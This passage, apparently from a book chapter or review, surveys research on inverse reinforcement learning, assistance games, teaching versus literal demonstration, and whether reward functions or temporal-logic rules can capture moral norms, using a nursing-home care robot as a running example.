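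The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she teaches this way. If she makes one of each, θ must now be between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still ½. If she makes two staples, the average is now about 0.22, which still favours staples. So her policy and the robot's are best responses to each other, whereas efficient behaviour is not a best response to a robot that runs IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that IRL depends on.

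A NIPS reviewer of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) asked in published comments whether this result arises only because the human and the robot have different options. In this example it does. If the robot could make 100 of a single product, its options would be the human's multiplied by 50. The comparison would then be between 102(1 − θ) and 51, which puts the threshold back at ½, and the human would have no reason to depart from efficient behaviour. Another possible reason to teach is that the human can show only one situation, but the robot will have to act in many.

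### Instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested that kind of case in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. A square's reward depended on its distance from several known points, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that only the human knew. The robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer the weights.

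The expert teacher collected as much reward as possible. The instructive teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path, where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals. The second term penalises a path for differing from φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect from a person with weights θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for a clearer lesson. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two areas of the grid had high rewards. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive teacher visited both areas.

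The experiment compared the two teachers on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. One measure was regret, the value the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. The other two were the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the paths expected under each. The instructive teacher did significantly better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features.

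A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, which works like β in the Boltzmann formula. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random. If it expects perfection, the teacher can't show it which reward function is hers, because many reward functions share the same best path. If it expects some noise, it can also learn from small departures from that path. Designers who want people to be able to teach a robot should therefore not make it assume that they are perfect, even if they nearly are.

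These conditions were ideal for teaching, because the teacher was an algorithm that knew θ exactly and knew how the robot learned. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the advantage might come from allowing only one demonstration. This seems likely to be part of it, since an expert who started from many squares would reveal more of the map.

### How people teach

Real people do change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper they first presented in 2016, give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone who is teaching a beginner may make a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see it, to get across that raw meat must not touch the other food. In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a teacher prefers demonstrations that would lead an observer to the right reward function:

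P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | demonstration)^α

where α measures how hard the teacher tries. The same idea explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

To test this, researchers recruited 60 people online and later excluded two for missing data. Each person moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. The researchers told participants which colours were safe. One group played only for points. The other group also learned that somebody else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score.

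The first group took short routes to the goal. The second group, the teachers, made detours over several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. On average, they revisited tiles 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times in the first group. The two groups still won about the same number of points. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, it inferred the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes, even though it did not account for teaching.

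Ho and colleagues didn't allow the algorithm to give the coloured tiles positive rewards. Without this limit, it could have inferred from all the going back and forth that people enjoy standing on orange tiles. Similarly, a learner that watched a nurse knock at the same door four times to teach a trainee to knock could infer that knocking is valuable in itself.

### Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

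A learner that knows the person is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved the CIRL game using models of people from cognitive science, in which the human teaches ("pedagogic") and the robot interprets her actions as teaching ("pragmatic"). Malik and colleagues found that such pairs invent signals in the cooking game. When the choice is between soup and a sandwich, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might mislead the robot. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot infers from it that she doesn't want soup. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while a robot using ordinary IRL, paired with a human who didn't teach, got it wrong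 up to half of the time.

This depends on both players sharing a convention for what the person's actions mean. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They call a person who just pursues their own goal literal, and a person who tries to inform the robot pedagogic. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

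In their example, a robot knows that pavement is allowed and wants to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from ½ to ⅓. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot has inferred a prohibition that doesn't exist. This seems a serious risk for moral rules, since a supervisor always leaves many permissible things undone.

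Milli and Dragan proved that mistakes in this direction are worse than mistakes in the other, in any game where the two players share their payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because, with a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

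They then tested both robots on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason seems to be that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations, such a mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. That explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better for predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the goals behind it.

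Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot on the ground that a literal one can be impossible to correct. A human and a robot are finishing a block structure. One possible shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. To a literal robot this is weak evidence, because someone who wanted the second shape might have started with the same block. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape was *b*, the new one is at most

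2b / (1 + b)

however rational it assumes the human to be. When *b* is below ⅓, this is still below ½, and the robot puts the last block on top. Had the human started on top instead, the robot would have completed the second shape at the side. Whatever she does, she gets the wrong shape.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top, since that move fits no other shape, so the block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result when each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the human. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate.

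I don't think this answers Milli and Dragan's objection, because the robot that picks up a faint signal also finds a signal in a person's choice of the pavement.

Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than the robot's assumption about it. With four possible recipes, teams in which the human taught made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over the robots' different models of her. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she made mistakes. Milli and Dragan similarly conclude that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

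### Without an agreed strategy

The optimal pair of policies assumes the two players can agree on a joint strategy before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow their half. Malik and colleagues' pilot study with 12 people partly avoided this problem by telling participants which robot expected to be taught and which would only observe. Ten of the 12 preferred the robot that expected teaching, but it made the right dish more often than the other robot only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Most participants had a technical background.

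Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied assistance games (now the more common name for CIRL) in which the players develop a strategy as they go. Over many rounds, their algorithms achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward from the best joint strategy, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after each round, so someone would need to score a moral learner's conduct every time.

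A more practical approach is to drop the joint strategy, model how people actually behave, and train the assistant to respond to that model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for house building in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions. Models that only maximised reward predicted these people's actions badly and built much faster than they did, so the researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

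The resulting assistant let real players finish a house in fewer actions. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest, although nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as a correction.

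### Teaching a moral rule

In all of these experiments with people, the researchers supplied θ. They told participants which tiles were safe or which dish to make, and the Minecraft players whose sessions trained the model saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. No one gives a nurse θ for moral questions. The nurse may be certain about knocking at a quiet door but unsure about glancing in on a sleeping resident at three in the morning. If the nurse decides on the spot, a robot that assumes it is being taught will treat a hesitant guess as a deliberate signal of a settled rule.

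Where the nurse knows the rule, deliberate teaching could help a great deal. Let *V* be the value of reaching a resident. In the earlier example, going straight in yields 0.9V − *p* and knocking first yields 0.81V, so the nurse should knock whenever *p* is above 0.09V. An ordinary delivery (*V* = 10) and an alarm (*V* = 100) placed *p* between 0.9 and 9. If the nurse's *p* is 5, the dividing line is at a *V* of about 56, and a teacher would pick cases close to it. They might knock for a resident who has dropped their glasses and is getting upset (*V* = 50), and go straight in to one who has slipped but seems unhurt (*V* = 60). These demonstrations place *p* between 4.5 and 5.4.

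The nurse can teach with a pair of cases, the second of which is a near violation, an entry that would have been wrong if the need had been slightly less. This works only if the robot already knows *V* in both cases, and a rule with many conditions would need many such pairs. Acting out a real violation is riskier, because a literal learner that sees the nurse walk in uninvited will take it as evidence that intrusions matter little. The nurse has to add a signal the robot already understands, such as "never do this".

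The robot can also ask the person questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, based on a language model, that compares asking a question, acting at once, and acting in the expectation that the user will correct it. It predicts the likely answers, estimates how much better it could act after each, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When corrections took little effort, it often acted first. Language models played the users, so we don't yet know how well this works with people.

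Suppose the care robot is 70% sure that the nurse would want it to go straight in. A right entry is worth 10, staying out is worth 0, and a question subtracts 1 for the nurse's trouble. Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If the penalty for a wrong entry is 20, going in without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the robot should ask. If the penalty is only 1, going in is worth 6.7, so the robot should go in and wait to be corrected. The two options are equally good at a penalty of about 3.3. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' design, the assistant knows such penalties in advance because the user can set them. But in the nursing home, the penalty for a wrong entry is the *p* that the robot was supposed to learn, so somebody has to tell it roughly how serious a breach would be before it can decide when to ask about the rule.

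## Can a reward function express a moral rule?

In the examples so far, the rule about knocking takes *p* points from the care robot for entering without permission, and the robot goes in anyway whenever the visit is worth more than *p*. Most people don't think staff may violate a resident's privacy whenever they gain enough by it. A designer can get closer to a real rule by making *p* very large, but then the robot may stay outside while a resident lies on the floor. The designer can also attach the penalty to a narrower feature, such as "entered without permission when nobody was in danger", which works if somebody knows the exception first.

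Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that the problem is more fundamental than the size of the penalty. They were responding to the suggestion by Russell and colleagues that IRL could give machines human values. Their argument is based partly on what people expect from anyone who acts morally and partly on mathematics.

### What a score leaves out

A recording of someone opening a fire hydrant shows only a person turning a valve. To judge the act, people also ask what the person meant to do and why. The person may have wanted to put out a fire, or to cool off the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave. People also ask which norms applied, such as a ban on using water in a drought, and what the person would have done if there had been no fire. Arnold and colleagues hold that moral judgement depends on intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals.

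They also imagine asking a robot in a queue what it is doing. It could answer that it is doing what it has learned counts as standing in line, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a line works. Only the last answer refers to a norm, and a robot that has only tracked people's preferences has no norm to refer to. It also cannot easily recognize that different actions may satisfy the same norm, as when one person calls a nurse for someone in pain and another sits and holds their hand.

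Their remaining objection is that a misbehaving robot is hard to correct. It has no stored rule that a person can look up and change, and it is hard to trace which demonstrations led to the mistake. They also show that a learner that watches shoplifters will learn to shoplift, and that it is hard to retrain for the same reasons.

This objection seems overstated for the simpler methods. When the reward is a weighted sum of named features, a designer can read the weight on "entered without permission" and change it. The robot can also answer some counterfactual questions by planning again, such as whether it would have knocked if the alarm had been silent. The objection is stronger for rewards stored in a neural network, and strongest when the robot has to give reasons. The person in the earlier queue example may have objected to pushing itself or only to the falls it causes, and a robot that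 learned from that person has no basis for giving either reason as its own.

### A rule about taking turns

The mathematical objection uses a world with three states and two norms, which Arnold and colleagues state with abstract letters. It is easier to follow as a story. Anna and Ben live in the nursing home and share a television. Every evening both wait for the remote control, and the care robot hands it to one of them, who chooses a film. The states are "Anna's film", "both waiting" and "Ben's film". The norms are:

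- After Anna's film, the next film must be Ben's.
- After Ben's film, the next film must not be Ben's.

A robot that follows both norms alternates between two actions in the same state. The state "both waiting" is the same every evening because it doesn't include whose film came last.

No reward function on these states can make the robot take turns. In "both waiting", giving someone the remote is worth its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, which is "Ben's film" or "Anna's film". Neither total depends on what happened the evening before, so if Ben's is higher today, it will be higher every evening. The designer can make the totals equal, but then taking turns is no better than letting Ben choose every time. Whatever the reward function, some policy that never alternates will therefore earn the maximum reward.

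Arnold and colleagues say that any policy of this kind breaks the norms half the time. That is true of a robot that tosses a fair coin, which is the best a robot without memory can do. If the robot picks Ben with probability *x*, the same person chooses two evenings in a row with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is never less than one half. A robot that always picks the same resident breaks the norms every evening except perhaps the first.

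One solution is to add the missing fact, who chose last, to the state. "Both waiting" then becomes two states, "both waiting, Anna chose last" and "both waiting, Ben chose last", and a penalty for handing the remote to whoever chose last is enough to express the rule. IRL could learn this penalty from a nurse who alternates between Anna and Ben.

Arnold and colleagues anticipate the reply that the state could include the relevant history, and object that this would require too many states. Different norms depend on different parts of the past, such as who went first, what somebody promised, or whether a resident has already refused. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts of this kind multiplies the number of states by about a million. To cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to contain the robot's entire history. The robot would then never be in the same state twice, and it couldn't apply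 what it learned in one state to the next without some way to determine which histories are morally alike, which IRL doesn't provide.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that designers who know in advance which parts of the past will matter practically know the norm already, so they don't need IRL. This overstates the case, because a designer may guess that consent matters in a nursing home without knowing how long it lasts or which kinds of care it covers, and a learner could fill in the rest. But the warning is fair for robots that work in many settings, where nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand.

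Another experiment tested IRL on a task about consent. A simulated robot should give care exactly when the person's last signal was consent. At each step the person consents with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if there is one, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states. A planner given the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard IRL program inferred a reward from them. In each of 500 trials, the robot that followed this reward took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps.

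This rule needs no more memory than the robot has, although Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory. A robot that obeys each new signal, and otherwise repeats its previous action, will follow the rule perfectly. The failure seems to come from the features given to the IRL program. These were the six states, so the reward could score states but not actions. The robot's actions also don't influence the person's next signal. Under any reward of this kind, the same action is therefore best in all six states, and the robot will favour either always giving care or never giving it. A reward for combinations of state and action would have been enough. The turn-taking example doesn't have this weakness, because it rules out rewards based on actions and next states as well as those based on states.

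### Early experiments with rewards

Between 2016 and 2020, several groups tried to produce moral behaviour with reward functions anyway. All of them used small simulated worlds, and none used recordings of real people.

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the correct moral standard as a hidden part of the state, much as CIRL treats θ. In the first dilemma, "Cake or Death", the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 each to two possibilities, that it ought to bake people cakes and that it ought to kill them. Baking one cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right. The wrong action is worth 0. The expected value is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the robot asks.

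This is the sensible choice, but a robot with nobody to ask would kill, because 1.5 is more than 0.5. Most people would want a robot in doubt about killing not to kill. For this robot to behave that way, somebody would have to add a large penalty for killing wrongly to its reward function.

In their second dilemma, "Burning Room", a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route earns a reward of 10 if the object arrives safely, but if there is a fire, the robot is destroyed seven times in ten. The long route earns 6, and the object burns on one trip in twenty. Losing the robot subtracts 20 from the reward if the person values it more than the object, and 5 otherwise. The robot can ask which the person values more, but asking subtracts 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask, and if there isn't, it should take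 the short route.

If the robot starts out undecided, however, their published values make asking worth at most 5.6 and the long route 5.7. The 5.7 leaves out a penalty of 10 for a burnt object. Including it lowers the long route to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, which makes asking the better choice. The result depends on small differences between numbers that the researchers set by hand. They also did not run IRL. The robot's question always received a complete and truthful answer, and they suggested that IRL could later supply such evidence from demonstrations.

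Two years later, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) introduced ethics shaping, which uses recordings of people going about their ordinary business. These are much easier to collect than recordings of people doing the robot's exact task well, which are expensive. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically most of the time. The designer writes a reward for the task alone, and the program adds a correction based on the human data. If people almost never take an action and the robot is more likely than they are to take it, the robot receives a penalty for taking it. If people nearly always take an action and the robot is less likely than they are to take it, the robot receives a bonus for taking it. The size of the correction depends on how much the robot's action probabilities differ from people's. In all other cases,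 the robot receives only the task reward.

In the first test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 per step. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. Stepping onto a quiet baby's square hurts the baby, and stepping onto a crying baby's square comforts it, but the task reward includes neither effect. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has many ways to treat the babies well without taking extra steps. The human behavior was simulated by random walkers programmed to avoid quiet babies and comfort nearby crying ones 95% of the time. Shaping reduced the number of quiet babies the robot ran over. The robot with shaping also comforted more crying babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route past several of them.

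Wu and Lin repeated the test with a simulated car. In one version, shaping clearly reduced the number of injured cats the car hit and did not significantly change collisions with other cars. In the other version, the car with shaping picked up more of the confused elderly people from the road, and its driving score was slightly lower.

Wu and Lin say that their method also overcomes the objection about norms that depend on the past, since the program can keep a queue of recent human data and discard older data. This would help when people stop following a norm, but not in the case of Anna and Ben, where the norm stays the same and the right action changes every evening.

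In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used IRL to teach a made-up rule in the video game Pac-Man. The rule was not to eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each. They first trained a policy to score as many points as possible, and it averaged 1,676. They then trained a second policy by running IRL on 100 demonstrations of play that avoided ghosts. A program generated these demonstrations under a penalty of 1,000 per ghost, with 3% random moves to imitate human error. This second policy averaged 1,269 points, when at most 1,370 are possible without eating ghosts, and it ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

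A third component then chose which policy to follow at each step. It learned to play for points until the ghosts became edible, then switch to the rule-abiding policy until the danger of breaking the rule had passed. An observer can see which policy the agent is following at any moment, which partly provides the inspection that Arnold and colleagues asked for. A number λ between 0 and 1 set the importance of the rule. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when it was above 0.22. The agent learned the rule from the demonstrations, but the designer decided how binding it was by choosing λ.

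The task was also easy for IRL because "ghosts eaten" was one of only four features. The learner had to learn a strongly negative weight for it, and did, but it made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game. In the reward behind the demonstrations, eating a ghost was at most twice as bad.

In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues address the growth in the number of states by separating the state, such as the robot's location, from the context, such as which guests at a party want a drink. Each norm has its own reward function over states, and a small neural network estimates from the state and context how relevant each norm currently is. The learner infers both the reward functions and the network from demonstrations.

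If each of ten guests may or may not want something, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts. Including the context in the state multiplies the number of states by 1,024. The work in each round of planning grows with the square of the number of states, so it increases by a factor of about a million. With one reward function per guest and one for the task, the work increases by a factor of 11.

Guo and colleagues tested this on a waiter crossing a 15-by-15 room and on a supply car following a marathon runner. The waiter should go to guests who want something and keep away from the others. The car should drive to a supply station only if the runner is going to rest there. From 500 demonstrations of each task, the learner came close to the programmed expert's behaviour. Its computing time grew in proportion to the number of guests or stations, while the time for three older IRL methods grew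 exponentially. One of these, Bayesian IRL, was still faster than the new learner at the sizes they tested, but with five supply stations it never learned to distinguish helping the runner from getting in the way.

The saving holds only if the robot's actions don't affect the context. That assumption is reasonable for thirsty guests but fails for turn-taking, because who chose the last film depends on whom the robot gave the remote to.

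### Learning norms in temporal logic

Arnold and colleagues wanted to keep learning from demonstrations but have the learner produce an explicit rule. They suggested linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", it has four operators:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
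- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, which it eventually does.

The first norm for the television is then G(Anna's film → X X Ben's film). Whenever Anna's film is on, Ben's must be on two steps later, because the step in between is spent waiting.

Kasenberg and colleagues describe a method for finding such formulas, which they call norm inference. It takes a Markov decision process without rewards, a list of basic propositions that may be true in each state, and a set of demonstrations, and it outputs one or more formulas. For each candidate formula, the program builds a small automaton, a machine with a few internal states that keeps track of the information about the past needed to evaluate the formula. For the television norms, that information is whose film came last. The program adds the automaton's state to the state of the world, so it works out what to add separately for each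 rule it considers.

The program compares candidate formulas by measuring how badly a sequence of events violates each one. It finds the smallest set of time steps that would have to be deleted for the rest of the sequence to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the norm is never to be in a room without permission, and a robot breaks it at steps 1 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the violation cost is 0.9 + 0.9³, or about 1.63. The program computes this cost for the demonstrated behaviour and subtracts the cost for random behaviour. A good norm gives a low result, because the demonstrators follow it and random behaviour tends to violate it. A formula that is always true scores zero, because random behaviour satisfies it too, so the trivial solutions that were a problem for Ng and Russell's method have no advantage here.

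The program selects for short formulas with low scores. It uses genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones.

Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run norm inference on the consent task. They say the method could find the rule in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complicated. Instead, they tested whether it can imitate a demonstrator who has no norms. In a 4-by-4 grid, they gave each cell a random reward and had an agent maximise its reward in 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. Over 50 trials, following the inferred "norms" often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator got. So a learner that infers rules may lose little reward if the person was only pursuing a goal. But it will also infer a norm where there is none, which could mislead anyone who reads the formula as a moral rule.

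Like IRL, norm inference needs someone to supply its vocabulary. If no proposition stands for "the resident has consented", no formula can mention consent.

### When one person's norms conflict

A nurse may believe both that staff should knock before entering and that they should let residents sleep. At three in the morning these norms conflict, and a method that looks for a single formula will miss that the nurse is weighing one against the other. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) start from a given list of norms in temporal logic and infer from demonstrations how much each norm matters to the person. Their program looks for weights, adding up to one, for which the behaviour with the smallest weighted norm violation best matches what the person did.

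The test used a 3-by-3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has two norms: always be in the top-left cell, and never be in the cell between the two corners. Its moves go wrong one time in five. The right route depends on the ratio of the norms' weights. If the weight on avoiding the middle cell is less than about 1.8 times the weight on reaching the top-left cell, the agent goes straight through. Above 14 times, it doesn't try to reach the top-left cell. For each pair of weights, the program received ten demonstrations of ten steps. The list of norms also included the opposites of the two real ones, as distractors.

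| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Demonstrated behaviour | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | goes through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | goes along the right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | gives up on the good cell | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's choices exactly. In the fourth, the program gave a weight of 0.066 to the false norm "never be in the good cell", and some of its choices were wrong. The error is understandable because an agent that has given up on a goal looks much like one that avoids it.

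The weights are approximate for the same reason that the nurse's demonstrations only put limits on *p*. Writing the norms in logic makes them readable, but when they conflict, the learner must again estimate their weights from behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that their violation cost treats a breach as worse the longer it lasts, which is probably wrong for real moral norms, since a push, for example, takes only a moment. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes the method impractical for real systems.

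### Learning what is forbidden

Other researchers have the designer write the task reward and use the demonstrations only to infer what is forbidden. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for this approach. An agent that starts from nothing has to learn about dangers by running into them, and constraints inferred from experts' behaviour can help it avoid doing so. Unlike a copied policy, these constraints can also apply to new tasks.

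To infer a prohibition, the learner first works out what an agent that cared only about the task would do. If that agent would very likely take some action, and no demonstrator ever takes it, the action is probably forbidden. This test is better than relying on absence alone, which would treat everything the nurse happens not to do as forbidden. It can still give the wrong answer if the nurse didn't take the shortcut for some other reason, such as not knowing about it.

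*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines this test with inductive logic programming, which looks for general rules that fit a set of examples. The paper's program receives the task, the demonstrations, background knowledge, and the form the rules may take. In each round, it finds the most tempting action that no demonstrator took and marks it as forbidden. A rule-learning program called ILASP then looks for rules that exclude all the forbidden actions and permit everything the demonstrators did. The main program applies these rules to the whole environment and works out what a self-interested agent would do under them before the next round.

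One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. An agent that doesn't know the rule can move three discs in five steps, while the shortest legal solution takes seven. The program detects that no demonstrator takes the five-step route. A single general rule can then cover many forbidden moves, so the program doesn't have to discover each one separately.

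Their other test used simulated road junctions, one with traffic lights and one where drivers give way to traffic from the right. The researchers measured how often the learned rules misclassified permitted and forbidden behaviour, and how a reinforcement learner performed when it had the rules from the start. Baert and colleagues report that the program found a compact set of rules. These sped up the learner's training, prevented all violations during and after training, and also worked in similar environments.

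In the notation that ILASP uses, a rule for the care robot could be

:- enter, not permission, not emergency

which says that these three conditions may never hold together. The exception is part of the rule, so nobody has to find a penalty that is large enough for ordinary visits and small enough for emergencies. A supervisor can read the rule and object to it. Baert and colleagues had this in mind, since recordings of real traffic include drivers who tailgate or speed up when the light turns amber. But their method assumes that the demonstrations contain no violations. If a nurse once walks in for no good reason, the rules have to permit it.

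Baert, one of the researchers, gives a later overview in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025). By then, constraint inference had moved from puzzles to simulated walking robots and to traffic with limits on speed and distance. In these experiments, Baert measured the reward the agents earned and how often they broke the constraints. He also transferred constraints learned from one simulated robot to another with a different body.

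Methods that worked in larger environments usually produced less readable rules. In a workshop paper, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) contrast methods that list forbidden states or give logical rules, which people can check, with methods that scale to complex problems but are hard to interpret. One compromise in Baert's thesis is a decision tree that describes safe behaviour as a set of ranges, such as a minimum distance at a given speed. He tested it on a simulated highway, where he measured collisions and time spent off the road.

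The search for temporal rules has become less restricted too. Many methods keep the search manageable by fixing the form of the formula or limiting its length. *ILCL* (2025) drops such templates and uses a genetic algorithm to build temporal logic constraints by exchanging parts between formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz did something similar in 2017, and the number of possible formulas is still the main obstacle.

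Baert also infers reward machines, which combine a reward function with a small automaton that records what has happened so far. One with two states, "Anna's turn" and "Ben's turn", can reward the care robot for taking turns. A reward function can therefore express this kind of rule if it has the right memory, and a program can learn some of that memory from demonstrations. Baert's program groups similar moments in the demonstrations into sub-goals and connects them in order. He applied it to a robot handling objects, where each step visibly changes the scene, whereas a resident's refusal may leave no change that a camera can detect.

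## Does behaviour show what people believe is right?

A nurse opens a resident's door without knocking. A learner that assumes the nurse is choosing well will infer that *p*, the penalty for an intrusion, is below 0.9. But the nurse may believe that they should have knocked. They may have meant to but been too tired (weakness of will), thought the room was empty (ignorance), spent ten years on a ward where nobody knocked (habit), or wanted to finish the round early (self-interest). The nurse can hold that belief in all of these cases, and the recording looks the same in each.

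Self-interest causes a different problem for IRL than ignorance, habit or weakness of will. A nurse who acts on a wish to get home early is acting well by their own reward function, so IRL can infer that function correctly and still miss the moral rule. The other three causes make the nurse fall short of their own standards, so IRL can get the reward function wrong as well.

### Learning from a shoplifter

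Arnold and colleagues illustrate self-interest with ShopWorld, a simulated shop with one trinket on the shelf. An agent with 50 dollars can pick up the trinket, put it back, pay for it or leave. The trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Each step in the shop subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and an agent that leaves without paying loses 100 if caught. Arnold and colleagues describe the probability of being caught, *q*, only as small.

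Ignoring the small time penalty, buying gives a reward of 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing gives 60 − 100*q* on average, so stealing is better whenever *q* is below 0.3. If the trinket cost more than 60 dollars, buying would never be worthwhile, and stealing would beat leaving empty-handed whenever *q* was below 0.6. When stealing has the highest expected reward, an ordinary reinforcement learner will learn to steal, and so will a robot that runs IRL on its behaviour. IRL is working as intended here. The agent's reward function has no term for honesty, so the inferred one has none either.

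Human shoppers usually have some objection to theft. Suppose this objection subtracts *g* from the value of stealing. If *q* is 0.05, stealing brings 55 − *g*, so a shopper who pays must have a *g* of at least 25, and one who steals must have a *g* of at most 25. If *q* is 0.4, stealing brings at most 20 and everybody pays. The learner then learns nothing about their honesty, so it has to watch people in situations where theft would benefit them.

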